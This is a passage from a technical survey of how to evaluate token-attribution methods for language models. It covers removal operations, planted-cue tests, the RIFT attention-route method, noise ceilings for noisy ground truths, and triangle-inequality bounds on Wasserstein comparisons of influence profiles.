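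The analyst can narrow down the cause by comparing how much the copies' outputs vary on several versions of a text. Suppose ten copies give the intact film review margins between 3.9 and 4.1, but margins between 0.5 and 3.5 when "great" is deleted. If the margins also vary widely across copies when "good" or "dull" replaces "great", the word probably affects the copies differently. If the margins are similar across copies for each fluent version and vary widely only after the deletion, an artifact is more likely.

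Agreement across seeds doesn't rule out an artifact, because fine-tuned copies that start from the same pretrained weights and share a tokenizer and an architecture can also share the artifact. If ten copies all use the first token as an attention sink, deleting a leading "The" will have an inflated effect in all of them.

### Changing the removal operation

Researchers can test for an artifact without a new model by changing how they remove tokens. If two removal operations disturb the text in different ways but give a token the same score, an artifact specific to one of them is unlikely to explain that score.

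Basu and Chakraborty compared deletion with filler, which replaces tokens with material from other texts. Each cell gives attention's win rate in percent, first under deletion and then under filler.

| Model | SST-2 | IMDB | e-SNLI | AG News |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 60.6 / 52.4 | 44.0 / 38.3 | 64.0 / 68.2 | 70.8 / 73.2 |
| LFM2 2.6B | 45.4 / 45.5 | 50.3 / 49.4 | 66.6 / 65.5 | 57.0 / 51.1 |
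| Llama 3.2 3B | 53.2 / 52.7 | 71.3 / 91.8 | 86.4 / 42.6 | 56.0 / 56.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 53.2 / 51.5 | 52.5 / 75.3 | 85.2 / 74.0 | 47.5 / 49.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 68.4 / 59.6 | 94.9 / 96.3 | 77.3 / 77.5 | 62.2 / 59.8 |
| Mistral 7B | 57.5 / 56.1 | 83.8 / 89.8 | 71.1 / 67.5 | 51.7 / 42.7 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 62.2 / 53.9 | 84.6 / 80.5 | 63.7 / 65.5 | 49.4 / 46.7 |

The largest gap is for Llama 3.2 on e-SNLI. Attention's win rate for this model was the highest of any model on that task under deletion, at 86.4 percent, but the lowest with filler, at 42.6 percent. Sampling noise can't account for this, since the 95 percent interval for the first figure runs from 82.1 to 90.7. An analyst would have concluded from deletion alone that attention finds the words this model depends on, and from filler alone that it does worse than chance.

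The gap between the deletion and filler results doesn't show which operation is distorting the measurement. Deletion shifts positions and shortens the text, while filler adds words that can support an answer of their own. Basu and Chakraborty acknowledge that their filler may retain some task-relevant information and so understate an explanation's quality. One could test which side effect matters here by deleting the tokens while keeping the other tokens' original position indices, or by trying several draws of filler.

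On short film reviews, deletion gave the higher win rate for six of the seven models. On long reviews, filler gave the higher win rate for four models, by more than 20 points for both versions of Llama. So no fixed correction would convert one kind of score into the other. In three of the 28 comparisons, changing the operation moved attention's win rate from above 50 percent to below it. Five comparisons crossed the paper's own threshold for positive evidence.

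Qwen's win rates on e-SNLI are nearly equal under the two operations, at 77.3 and 77.5 percent. Basu and Chakraborty reasonably take this as a sign that attention is faithful there, but it is not conclusive. The averages could match even if attention succeeded on different texts under each operation, so the analyst should also compare the results text by text. The operations may also share an artifact, because words from another text can break a sentence as badly as a gap does. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) defines an attribution as faithful if it predicts the effects of the edits and the model's training covered edits of that kind. When the training covered neither kind of edit, agreement between the two meets only the first condition.

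The analyst should also compare the gap between removal operations with the variation caused by other choices, such as the wording of the prompt. Across five prompt wordings, GPT-2's win rate for attention on short film reviews ranged from 43.4 to 72.7 percent, a wider spread than the 8-point gap between deletion and filler. With the standard wording, GPT-2 classified only 52 percent of the reviews correctly, about as well as guessing, so the analyst should first confirm that the model can do the task.

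Which explanation does better also depends on the task. For Llama 3.1 under deletion, gradients beat attention on e-SNLI (97.2 to 85.2 percent), but attention did better on short film reviews (53.2 to 46.0 percent) and news topics (47.5 to 42.2 percent).

### Planting a cue

The checks so far all use tokens whose true importance the analyst doesn't know. The analyst can create a token of known importance by training a model on data in which a planted word determines the label.

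Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, developed an influential version of this test for BERT and an LSTM. They enlarged three datasets by 20 percent each with copies of existing texts, inserted special tokens that never occurred in the originals into the copies, and set each copy's label by a rule. In the simplest rule, one token meant label 0 and another meant label 1. In the second, a token determined the label only if another special token was also present. In the third, the order of two tokens determined the label.

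They then checked that the models used the cue. On test texts whose labels followed the rule, models trained with the cue scored at least 99.7 percent, while models trained on the original data scored 50 percent. Nothing else in those texts could predict the label, so the planted tokens had to be the most important. Accuracy on ordinary texts fell by at most 0.6 points on average.

The test measures precision, the share of the top-ranked one or two tokens that were planted. Ranking tokens by the size of BERT's gradient gave a precision of at least 99 percent in seven of the nine combinations of dataset and rule. The precision of integrated gradients depended heavily on the blank input at the start of their path. For the single-token rule on short film reviews, it was 29 percent with a zero vector and 71 percent with the mask token.

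Researchers can also use a planted cue to compare removal operations, since the model and the correct answer stay the same. Bastings and colleagues ran LIME on BERT with 3,000 damaged copies per text. Average precision over the nine combinations was 83 percent with the unknown-word token, 78 percent with the mask token and 76 percent with deletion. They suggest that fine-tuning had included the unknown-word token but not the mask token. The largest difference was in short film reviews when the cue needed a second token, where precision was 88 percent with the unknown-word token and 63 percent with deletion. For the LSTM, the unknown-word token and deletion both averaged 85 percent.

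All these results come from a single training run per model, which makes them risky to rely on. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2022), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, gave beer reviews random labels, then changed the articles in each review to "the" if its label was positive and "a" if it was negative. A model that ignored the articles could expect only 50 percent accuracy. Their model exceeded 97 percent, so it must have used them, yet its attention layer gave the articles 8.6 percent of the weight, only slightly more than their 7.9 percent share of the words.

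They repeated the test with the cue only in the first half of each review. In the first run, attention focused almost entirely on the informative articles, but over 11 runs those articles received an average of only 15.9 percent of the attention. The standard deviation was 25.7, which would fit one run above 90 percent and ten around 8. All the runs had high accuracy, so anyone who stopped after the first would have drawn the wrong conclusion about attention.

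To test leave-one-out itself, an analyst has to avoid backup evidence. In the beer reviews, every article carries the same cue, so deleting one changes little, however much the model relies on articles as a group. In the design with special tokens, the sentiment of the review matches the planted label about half the time, so the model may give the same answer after the cue is deleted. Texts in which the cue and the sentiment conflict are better for this test. Bastings and colleagues tried such texts for their own methods and got very similar results.

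If leave-one-out fails to rank the cue first in these texts, something is wrong with the operation or the choice of output. Success is less informative, partly because the cue is so strong. An artifact of 0.5 won't hide a token that moves the margin by 6, but it can easily reorder ordinary words whose effects are 0.3 each. Deletion also works unusually well on inserted tokens, because removing one restores the original, grammatical sentence, whereas deleting "liked" breaks it. The analyst can make the test harder by planting weaker cues or replacing existing words instead of inserting new ones.

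A planted cue shows only how the model treats that cue. For the LSTM, multiplying gradients by the input found the single token every time in long film reviews, but its precision was 35 percent when the cue needed a second token. In *MetaBackdoor* (2026), integrated gradients concentrated on a planted word, but when the cue was the length of the text, they spread over the tokens around and after the threshold. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) planted invented facts in training documents and found that repetition and distracting documents made the sources harder to identify. That test traced documents rather than input tokens, but long prompts also contain repetition and distractors.

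Formal languages follow explicit rules throughout, so models trained on them offer a broader kind of known answer. *Finding Structure in Language Models* (2024) notes that formal languages provide firmer guarantees about a model's behaviour, but Bastings and colleagues warn that results from fully synthetic data may not hold for real text.

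## Scoring predictions against noisy measurements

When analysts plant a cue, they know which token should matter most. For ordinary tokens, they can only compare a prediction with measured influence, which can change when someone repeats the measurement. For example, "great" gets one score when it is replaced with "dull" and a different score when it is replaced with "good". A correlation of 0.6 with such scores could be mediocre or close to the best any prediction could achieve, depending on the measurement's reliability, meaning how well two repetitions agree. Jin and colleagues reported reliability alongside the scores of their own prediction, RIFT, so readers can work out how good those scores are.

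### The best single route through the attention graph

RIFT treats a transformer as an electrical network. In each layer, a link connects every position to itself and to each later position that can attend to it. A link's conductance $c$ is its attention weight after the same averaging that rollout uses, over heads and then with the identity matrix. Its resistance is $1/c$. A route from an input token to the answer position takes one link per layer, and the token's score is the inverse of the lowest total resistance among its routes:

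$$\text{RIFT}(s) = \left(\min_{\text{routes from } s}\; \sum_{\ell} \frac{1}{c_\ell}\right)^{-1}$$

In the earlier two-layer example, "great" reached the verdict through "liked" with attention weights of 0.3 and 0.5. The conductances are 0.15 and 0.25, so this route has a resistance of 6.7 + 4.0 = 10.7. If no other route has a lower resistance, "great" scores 1/10.7 = 0.09. Rollout adds up all routes, so many weak ones can outweigh a strong one. RIFT counts only the route with the lowest resistance, and one weak link can greatly increase a route's resistance, since a conductance of 0.01 adds 100.

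In 94 to 100 percent of prompts, depending on the dataset, the best route for the token that held the answer changed position only once. RIFT uses only the attention weights for the intact prompt, so it involves no unfamiliar input and gives the same scores every time.

### Twelve tokens, two replacements each

The ground truth comes from a separate experiment on the same prompts.

1. Choose 12 tokens. In the synthetic prompts, these are the words of the record or records that lead to the answer, up to six words from other records, and some background words. In a Wikipedia paragraph, they are the answer word, up to five words that also occur in the question, and random words from the rest of the paragraph.
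2. Measure each token's influence as described earlier, by averaging the absolute effects of two random replacements from the same class. The output is the answer margin for synthetic prompts and the answer's log-probability for Wikipedia questions.
3. Compute the Spearman correlation between the 12 averages and the predictions, and average that correlation over prompts.

In the synthetic prompts, the model had to find the letter that belongs to a word, follow a chain from one word to another and then to a letter, or recall the first of two conflicting letters. Jin and colleagues tested three Qwen3 models with 1.7 or 4 billion parameters and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct.

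They had first tried to predict influence with effective resistance, which lets current spread over all routes at once, but it was almost unrelated to the measured influence in 192 exploratory prompts for each of two models. RIFT did far better on the same prompts. Because a method chosen for doing well on some data usually looks better on those data than on new data, they then tested RIFT on 576 new prompts, in nine datasets of 64. They fixed the decision rule before measuring influence on these prompts. RIFT had to beat rollout, attention flow and a simple ranking by distance from the answer in every dataset, with a 95 percent interval entirely above zero.

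RIFT passed all 27 comparisons, and the smallest lower bound of any interval was 0.16. However, the comparisons are not all independent. In the Qwen3 models, attention flow ranked the tokens from earliest to latest in all but one of 384 prompts, which is the reverse of the distance ranking.

### What a perfect prediction would score

Beating weak competitors doesn't show how close a prediction is to the best possible score. To find that limit, call a token's average absolute change over all the replacements its class allows its target value. One replacement gives the target value plus an error that depends on the word drawn. Let $\tau^2$ be the variance of the target values across tokens and $\sigma^2$ the variance of the errors. If the errors of two replacements are independent of each other and of the target values, the two measurements correlate at

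$$r = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+\sigma^2}$$

A perfect prediction equals the target values, so it has no error of its own. Its correlation with one measurement is

$$\frac{\tau}{\sqrt{\tau^2+\sigma^2}} = \sqrt{r}$$

Averaging two measurements halves the error variance, which raises the limit to

$$\frac{\tau}{\sqrt{\tau^2+\sigma^2/2}} = \sqrt{\frac{2r}{1+r}}$$

Neuroscientists call such a limit a noise ceiling. *Accuracy of Noise Ceiling Estimators for Brain Scores* (Maier, Gruaz and colleagues, 2026) derives the same kind of limits for models that predict brain recordings.

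The table shows the results of applying the formulas to the nine datasets. In each pair, the first figure is RIFT's correlation and the second is the ceiling. "Interleaved" means that background prose separated the records in every task. The last column is RIFT's correlation with one replacement, divided by its ceiling.

| Model and text | Agreement of two replacements | RIFT / ceiling, one replacement | RIFT / ceiling, average of two | Share of ceiling, one replacement |
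|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B base, records | 0.61 | 0.49 / 0.78 | 0.53 / 0.87 | 63% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, records | 0.71 | 0.60 / 0.84 | 0.63 / 0.91 | 71% |
| Qwen3-4B, records | 0.67 | 0.51 / 0.82 | 0.53 / 0.90 | 62% |
| Qwen3-1.7B base, interleaved | 0.67 | 0.53 / 0.82 | 0.55 / 0.90 | 65% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, interleaved | 0.59 | 0.54 / 0.77 | 0.59 / 0.86 | 70% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, records | 0.62 | 0.48 / 0.79 | 0.52 / 0.87 | 61% |
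| Llama-3.2-3B, interleaved | 0.67 | 0.55 / 0.82 | 0.60 / 0.90 | 67% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, Wikipedia | 0.67 | 0.63 / 0.82 | 0.68 / 0.90 | 77% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, Wikipedia | 0.63 | 0.61 / 0.79 | 0.67 / 0.88 | 77% |

For Qwen3 on Wikipedia questions, RIFT predicted the results of one replacement 77 percent as well as a perfect prediction could. Jin and colleagues emphasise a different comparison, in which RIFT did 93 percent as well as the other replacement. Both figures are correct, but the second can exceed 100 percent because the other replacement is itself a noisy measurement. It scored 0.67, while a perfect prediction would score 0.82, or 122 percent as much. Jin and colleagues acknowledge this room for improvement and put the maximum for the averaged scores at 0.86 to 0.91.

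Researchers in other fields often mistakenly treat the agreement itself as the ceiling on a model's correlation with the data. *How Much Variance Does Your Model Explain?* points out that the agreement between two halves of a dataset, once adjusted for the halved amount of data, is the largest share of variance a model can explain, not the largest correlation it can reach. The paper's review of published studies suggests that most make this error, which makes their models look closer to the limit than they are.

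Comparing variances throughout avoids the confusion. *What Will Post-Training Fix?* (2026), which predicts the problems a language model will learn to solve, divides the squared correlation by the reliability. For Qwen3 on Wikipedia questions, that gives $0.63^2/0.67$, or 59 percent of the explainable variance. The 93, 77 and 59 percent figures all describe the same result, so a reader needs to know which ratio a paper uses.

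Equal correlations can also reflect unequal performance. RIFT's correlation with the averaged scores was 0.68 on both the two-step synthetic task and the Wikipedia questions. Scores from two replacements correlated at 0.84 on the synthetic task and 0.65 on the Wikipedia questions, so the ceilings were 0.96 and 0.89. RIFT reached 71 percent of the ceiling on the synthetic task and 77 percent on the Wikipedia questions, although the synthetic figure comes from only 34 prompts.

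Using more replacements raises the ceiling. With $K$ replacements per token it is

$$\sqrt{\frac{Kr}{1+(K-1)r}}$$

For $r = 0.67$, five replacements give 0.95 and ten give 0.98. Replacing each of 12 tokens ten times takes 120 altered runs per prompt, compared with 24 in the original design. A prediction's raw correlation should rise as the noise shrinks, even though the prediction hasn't changed. Raw correlations from papers that use different numbers of replacements therefore aren't directly comparable.

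The analyst also chooses what counts as noise. The models always return the same output for the same altered prompt, so the only noise in this experiment comes from the choice of replacement word. Li and Ni (2026), in *Measured or Real?*, recommend averaging over a factor only if its settings are interchangeable and the reported result doesn't name them. Random words from one class meet both conditions, but deletion and replacement meet neither because each defines a different token influence. Averaging them would hide a difference that the analyst should report.

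### How far to trust the ceiling

Jin and colleagues call their ceiling a heuristic because its derivation is for ordinary correlations, but they average rank correlations over prompts. Kitagawa, Nybom and Stuhler (2018), in *Measurement Error and Rank Correlations*, found no simple conditions that guarantee that noise shrinks a Spearman correlation towards zero. In their simulation, both variables were normally distributed and had errors with half the variance of the true values. The Spearman correlation fell by about a third, almost exactly as the formula for ordinary correlations predicts.

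Token influence is unlikely to follow a normal distribution, since a few tokens usually matter a lot and most hardly matter at all. Suppose only two of the 12 tokens affect the answer, such as "river" and "M" in the record "river: M". Both replacements rank these two above the other ten, but the order within each group is random. The two rankings have an average correlation of 0.42. A prediction that marks the two relevant tokens and leaves the other ten tied has an average correlation of $\sqrt{0.42} \approx 0.65$ with either ranking.

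But RIFT and most other methods give every token a different score. If a method ranks the right two tokens highest and orders the rest arbitrarily, its average correlation is only 0.42, even though it has found every token with a real effect. When many tokens have no real effect, the highest correlation such methods can reach in practice is below the formula's ceiling, so the percentages in the table may understate RIFT's performance.

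Averaging over prompts causes a smaller error. If two replacements agree at 0.90 on half the prompts and 0.44 on the other half, applying the formula to the mean agreement of 0.67 gives a ceiling of 0.82. Applying it to each half separately and averaging the results gives 0.81.

Correcting each prompt's correlation separately would be a mistake. The textbook correction divides an observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two variables' reliabilities. RIFT's scores don't vary between runs, so only the measurement's reliability would matter. With only 12 tokens, the estimated reliability for one prompt can easily fall near zero, and dividing by its square root then gives absurd results. Li and Ni applied the correction to two scores for how hard a training image is, in each of 100 classes of about 500 images. The corrected correlation exceeded 1 in absolute value for 70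 of the classes, and the largest was about 24,000.

They correct only when both reliabilities are significantly above zero, and then divide by a cautious upper estimate of each. In simulations with 500 units and true reliabilities of 0.2, this cut the mean squared error from 0.105 to 0.048. With 20 units, no correction was made in 94 percent of runs. The agreement between replacements is much higher than 0.2, but 12 tokens is a smaller sample than 20 units, so pooling many prompts before estimating a ceiling is safer.

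### Relevant words and the rest

A high correlation can come mostly from the easy distinction between tokens in the relevant records and all other tokens. Jin and colleagues evaluated an "oracle" that is given the correct grouping and assigns the same score to every token in a group. On the synthetic prompts, the oracle correlated with the averaged measurements at 0.65 to 0.70, compared with 0.52 to 0.63 for RIFT.

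The comparison is somewhat unfair to RIFT because the oracle is given the answer's location and benefits from its ties. But it shows that agreement with the ground truth on these prompts depends mostly on separating relevant tokens from irrelevant ones. RIFT does this very well, scoring the relevant token higher in 95 to 99 percent of random pairs of one relevant and one irrelevant token, compared with 58 to 73 percent for rollout.

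The results are weaker for the other tokens. For synthetic tokens outside the relevant records, the effects measured with two replacements correlated with each other at only 0.29 to 0.43, and RIFT correlated with the effects at 0.19 to 0.33. Noise would limit the correlation with the average of two replacements to 0.67 to 0.78. RIFT reached at most about half of that limit, so noise explains only part of its low correlation on these tokens.

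On the Wikipedia questions, RIFT ranked the answer word first of the 12 in 55 of 64 prompts for Qwen3 and 60 of 64 for Llama. It also beat an oracle that marked the answer word and the words shared with the question, by 0.68 to 0.61 for Qwen3 and 0.67 to 0.60 for Llama. Among the remaining words, RIFT's correlation with the effects was 0.44 for Qwen3 and 0.42 for Llama, roughly 55 percent of the ceiling. This is better evidence that RIFT captures more than the answer's location.

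The choice of tokens affects all these figures. The synthetic prompts had 129 to 298 tokens, and the 12 chosen tokens included far more relevant words than a random sample would. If the experiment had covered every token, background words with small and noisy effects would have dominated the rankings, and both the reliability and RIFT's score would probably have been lower. The published correlations are encouraging for using RIFT to find the source of an answer, but less informative for ranking all the words in a prompt, for example to decide which to cut.

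### When the repetitions share an artifact

The ceiling formulas count every repeatable effect as signal, including artifacts. If both random words break the grammar of a Wikipedia sentence, and the broken grammar changes the output both times, the formulas count that shared change as signal.

Suppose the effect of losing a token's information, the artifact, and the random error vary independently across tokens, each with a variance of 1. The table compares a measurement that includes all three with the same measurement without the artifact.

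| | No artifact | Artifact in both replacements |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement of two replacements | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| Apparent ceiling, one replacement | 0.71 | 0.82 |
| Score of a perfect prediction of reliance | 0.71 | 0.58 |

The artifact makes the measurement more reliable but less valid, meaning it is a worse measure of the quantity the analyst wants. The best possible prediction of reliance now scores 0.58, so anyone who took 0.82 as the highest achievable score would think the prediction had failed to explain much of the signal.

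The agreement of 0.67 in this invented case is the same as for Qwen3 on Wikipedia questions, where RIFT scored 0.63. If the artifact in the Qwen3 measurements were as large as in the invented case, RIFT could have scored so well only by predicting part of the artifact. Nothing in the experiment suggests that the artifact is that large, but the reliability figures can't rule it out. Two replacements agreed about equally well on Wikipedia text and on the synthetic records, although many replacements in the records leave a valid prompt.

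Brain recordings have the same problem. Maier and colleagues note that noise shared between repetitions inflates every ceiling estimator they studied. Changes in heart rate or gaze that always accompany the same moment of a film also count as signal, although they don't come from neurons. This is harmless for predicting the recording, but not for learning how the brain processes the film. In the same way, predicting a model's response to an edit differs from predicting its reliance on a token.

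When an open-weight model runs deterministically, deleting the same token always gives the same leave-one-out score, so the reliability and the ceiling are both 1. Neither value measures how much of the score comes from broken grammar or shifted positions.

*Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (Campbell and Fiske, 1959) describes reliability as agreement between two very similar methods and validity as agreement between two very different ones. In one of its examples, a 1937 study of drives in animals, hunger and thirst both measured with an activity wheel correlated at 0.87, about as highly as repeated measurements of the same drive on the wheel. Hunger measured on the wheel correlated at only 0.48 with hunger measured by an obstruction box, so the wheel's scores evidently depended heavily on the wheel itself. By this standard, two random replacements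 are close to the same method used twice, and agreement between them is evidence of reliability more than validity.

A correction for noise can depend heavily on whether reliability is measured within one study or across several. In *Post-transcriptional regulation across human tissues*, Franks, Airoldi and Slavov (2015) compared estimates of how protein levels vary across 12 tissues. Estimates from the same study agreed much better than estimates from different studies, so the researchers concluded that most of the noise was specific to the study. Levels of messenger RNA, the template for proteins, explained only 8 percent of the variation on average. When they corrected for noise using the lower reliability found across studies, the data were consistent with messenger RNA explaining about 50 percent, although they warned that this estimate was itself unreliable. The correction would have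 been much smaller if they had used the higher agreement within studies.

Repetitions can also share an error in the intact output $f(x)$, because every leave-one-out score subtracts an altered output from it. If the analyst has to estimate $f(x)$ by sampling answers from a closed model, an error in the estimate enters every token's score. Suppose removing one token lowers the margin by 0.2 and removing another raises it by 0.4, but the estimate of $f(x)$ is 0.5 too high. The analyst then measures drops of 0.7 and 0.1, so ranking the tokens by absolute score puts them in the wrong order. Repeating the edits with the same estimate of $f(x)$ will reproduce that order, and the scores will appear highly reliable.

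Li and Ni simulated a similar problem, in which one position error affected two successive measurements of an object's movement. Their estimate of how far the object tended to keep its direction was off by 0.44 on average. Dividing by a reliability could not have removed this bias. Pairing two independent sets of readings and then correcting for noise reduced the average error to 0.0007. The equivalent for token influence is to sample a fresh set of intact answers for each repetition.

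Scores can also be misleading when the prediction and the ground truth share errors. *Corruption of the Pearson correlation coefficient by measurement error* explains that independent errors always weaken a correlation, whereas correlated errors can strengthen it. RIFT isn't given the replacement words, so its predictions can't share the random part of the error. A method that learns from the results of some replacements and then predicts those same results could share it, and its score might even exceed the ceiling.

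### Rollout's standing under gradient labels

Jin and colleagues also scored the predictions against two versions of gradient influence on the seven synthetic datasets. The first measured how sensitive the model's final internal vector is to each token, and RIFT led on six datasets. The second used the gradient of the answer margin, and RIFT led on five.

The exceptions were the instruction-tuned Qwen3 models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, on the records without full interleaving. RIFT had beaten rollout by 0.34 for the smaller model and 0.50 for the larger when scored against the replacement scores, with intervals far above zero. Rollout matched or beat RIFT when both were scored against the gradients.

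Noise in the gradients can't explain the change, because computing the same gradient twice gives the same result. The more likely reason is that replacement scores and gradients measure different quantities. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) argues that the term "faithfulness" doesn't settle which quantity to measure, so two criteria can disagree because they specify different relations between a model and an explanation. Agreement between replacements was 0.71 for the smaller model and 0.67 for the larger, among the highest of the nine datasets, and didn't show that rollout's ranking depended on the choice of ground truth. An analyst who started from gradients would have had no reason to prefer RIFT to rollout for these two models.

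## Judging a prediction when ground truths disagree

RIFT clearly beat rollout when Jin and colleagues scored both against word replacements, but not always when they scored them against gradients. Two ground truths can favour different predictions even if neither contains noise or artifacts.

Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) proved in *Back to the Baseline* that, for linear models, the importance method that scores best depends on whether the analyst sets a feature to zero or adds random noise to it. Suppose the output is $2a + b$, with $a = 0.5$ and $b = 3$. Setting $a$ to zero changes the output by 1 and setting $b$ to zero changes it by 3, so $b$ matters more. Adding 0.5 to $a$ changes the output by 1 and adding 0.5 to $b$ changes it by 0.5, so $a$ matters more. A linear model applies the same weights to familiar and unfamiliar inputs, so out-of-distribution inputs can't explain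 the disagreement.

In a deep image network, the ranking of more than 15 importance methods depended heavily on which values replaced the removed pixels. The ranking was more consistent in a reversed test, which starts from a blank image and restores the most important pixels first. But 80 percent of the score in that test came from images far out of distribution, so the consistency may itself be an artifact.

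An analyst with two ground truths needs to know which conclusions hold under both. Sometimes the distance between the two ground truths is enough to determine this.

### Predicting influence from attention and residual mixing

Herasimchyk and colleagues predict influence profiles by extending rollout. As in rollout, they multiply one matrix per layer, and the last row of the product is the predicted profile. Each matrix mixes attention $A_t$ with the identity matrix $I$:

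$$R_t = (1-\lambda_t)\,I + \lambda_t A_t$$

Abnar and Zuidema's rollout sets $\lambda_t$ to one half in every layer, and an attention-only theory sets it to 1. Herasimchyk and colleagues instead measure it in each model. With $x$ for the residual stream that enters the layer and $a$ for what attention adds,

$$\lambda_t = \frac{\lVert x+a\rVert + \lVert a\rVert - \lVert x\rVert}{2\,\lVert x+a\rVert}$$

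If $x$ has length 3 and $a$ has length 1, this "norm-Shapley" coefficient is 0.25 when they point in the same direction, 0.18 when they are perpendicular and 0 when they point in opposite directions. A simpler "relative-norm" coefficient, $\lVert a\rVert/(\lVert x\rVert+\lVert a\rVert)$, is 0.25 in all three cases because it does not account for cancellation.

For models with ALiBi, they remove the content of the text from the attention scores, so $A_t$ depends only on the distance between tokens. Doing the same under rotary encoding would also remove the positional signal, so for those models they average each token's contribution to the attention update over many texts. Neither calculation uses measured influence.

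The theory explains why profiles are often U-shaped. The causal mask lets information flow only from earlier tokens to later ones, so each additional layer shifts weight towards the start of the text. The residual stream, which keeps information at its own position, and the positional encodings both give more weight to the most recent tokens. With a fixed $\lambda_t$, the shift towards the start outweighs these effects in deep models, and both rival predictions put nearly all the influence at the start.

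### A safety margin from the triangle inequality

Herasimchyk and colleagues compare profiles by Wasserstein distance. Imagine each profile as a pile of earth with a total weight of 1. The distance is the least work needed to turn one pile into the other, where work is the weight moved times how far it moves. They scale positions so that the first and last tokens are a distance of 1 apart. Moving a tenth of the influence from the first token to the last therefore costs 0.1, and moving it only to the middle costs 0.05. For texts of $n$ tokens, with $P_k$ and $Q_k$ for the total influence of the first $k$ tokens in each profile,

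$$W(p,q) = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{k=1}^{n-1} \lvert P_k - Q_k\rvert$$

The paper's tests covered ten models with 3 to 176 billion parameters and 1,000 web texts of 256 tokens each. The mean distance to the blank-out profile was 0.10 for the paper's rollout, 0.64 for the attention-only version and 0.63 for fixed mixing. The rollout's mean distance to the gradient profile was also 0.10. The two measured profiles were 0.06 apart on average.

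Wasserstein distance obeys the triangle inequality, so going from one profile to another by way of a third is never shorter than going directly. For a prediction $p$, a gradient profile $g$ and a blank-out profile $b$, it follows that

$$\lvert W(p,b) - W(p,g)\rvert \le W(g,b)$$

Changing the ground truth therefore moves a prediction's score by at most $D = W(g,b)$, the distance between the two ground truths. In the worst case, the leading prediction's distance from the ground truth rises by $D$ and its rival's falls by $D$, so the ranking cannot change if the original gap between these distances exceeds $2D$.

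In falcon-rw-7b, a model with ALiBi, the gradient and blank-out profiles are 0.10 apart, so a lead under one is guaranteed to hold under the other only if it exceeds 0.20. Against gradients, the adaptive rollout scored 0.03 and fixed mixing scored 0.63, where lower is better. That lead of 0.60 is well above the threshold, and it is the same under blank-out, where the scores were 0.09 and 0.69. The relative-norm version scored 0.19 against gradients, so the norm-Shapley version leads it by only 0.16, which is not guaranteed to hold under blank-out.

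Herasimchyk and colleagues report relative-norm scores only for gradients, so the rule is useful for the other models too. A negative lead in the table means the relative-norm version did better.

| Model | Relative-norm | Norm-Shapley | Lead of norm-Shapley | $2D$ | Ranking guaranteed by the rule? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| falcon-rw-7b | 0.19 | 0.03 | 0.16 | 0.20 | No |
| mpt-7b | 0.09 | 0.15 | −0.06 | 0.16 | No |
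| mpt-30b | 0.16 | 0.02 | 0.14 | 0.06 | Yes |
| bloom-7b1 | 0.04 | 0.13 | −0.09 | 0.12 | No |
| bloom-176b | 0.08 | 0.11 | −0.03 | 0.12 | No |
| qwen2.5-7b | 0.29 | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.12 | Yes |
| qwen2.5-32b | 0.38 | 0.11 | 0.27 | 0.12 | Yes |
| qwen2.5-72b | 0.48 | 0.12 | 0.36 | 0.16 | Yes |
| qwen3-8b-base | 0.24 | 0.09 | 0.15 | 0.06 | Yes |
| smollm3-3b-base | 0.42 | 0.11 | 0.31 | 0.06 | Yes |

The norm-Shapley coefficient's advantage is guaranteed in all five models with rotary encoding but in only one of the five with ALiBi. Knowing one of the blank-out distances can settle more cases. In bloom-176b, the norm-Shapley version's distance to blank-out was 0.17, while the relative-norm version's can be at most 0.08 + 0.06 = 0.14, so the relative-norm version is closer to both ground truths. In falcon-rw-7b, the norm-Shapley version's distance to blank-out was 0.09 and the relative-norm version's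 can't be less than about 0.09, so at worst the norm-Shapley version roughly ties.

The margin is reasonable because real scores do move that far. The adaptive rollout's distance rose from 0.11 to 0.17 in bloom-176b and from 0.12 to 0.20 in qwen2.5-72b, in each case by the full distance between the two ground truths. Both averages are 0.10, so they don't show these changes.

The lead over fixed mixing is safe in all ten models at 256 tokens. On Wikipedia texts of 2,048 tokens, it shrinks to 0.06 in falcon-rw-7b, 0.02 in mpt-7b and 0.01 in bloom-7b1. Herasimchyk and colleagues give no blank-out profiles for that length. If the ground truths differ about as much at 2,048 tokens as at 256, none of these three leads is safe. The distances also have no confidence intervals, so a lead of 0.01 could disappear with another sample of texts.

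### A weak rival and a remaining error

The adaptive rollout's large lead over its two rivals is less impressive than it looks, because a flat profile, which gives every position the same influence and requires no theory, would also beat them easily. Attention-only rollout puts nearly all its weight on the first token, so its distance is roughly the average position of the measured influence, on a scale from 0 to 1. A flat profile is between 0.13 and 0.27 from any profile with an average position of 0.63. The adaptive rollout's 0.10 is better than that on average, but in mpt-7b it is 0.15 from the gradient profile and might not beat a flat profile.

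Herasimchyk and colleagues note that their rollout's error of 0.10 is of the same order as the distance of 0.06 between the two measurements. They treat this as a rough calibration, not as a lower limit on the error. By the triangle inequality, however, a prediction's distances to the two ground truths must add up to at least $D$, the distance between them. In falcon-rw-7b, the sum is 0.12 and the minimum is 0.10, so no prediction could make the sum much smaller. In smollm3-3b-base, the sum is 0.22 and the minimum is 0.03. Averaged over the ten models, the sum is 0.20 and the minimum is 0.06, so disagreement between the ground truths explains only a minor part of the error.

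The 0.06 does not measure an artifact of blanking either, because the two scores differ in output as well as in the change to the input. The gradient score uses the probability of the predicted token, while the blank-out score uses its logit. The scores also weight texts differently, since a probability responds most to small changes when the prediction is uncertain, and texts with uncertain predictions can therefore dominate the gradient profile. Computing the gradient of the logit as well would separate the effect of the output from the effect of the input change.

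An inflated score for the first token is unlikely to be the main reason that the blank-out and gradient profiles disagree. Zeroing the first token can remove an attention sink, which might inflate that token's score and pull the blank-out profile towards the start. But the published distances show that the attention-only rollout is further from the blank-out profile than from the gradient profile in eight of the ten models, which means that blank-out places influence slightly later on average. The change of output could still have masked a small effect.

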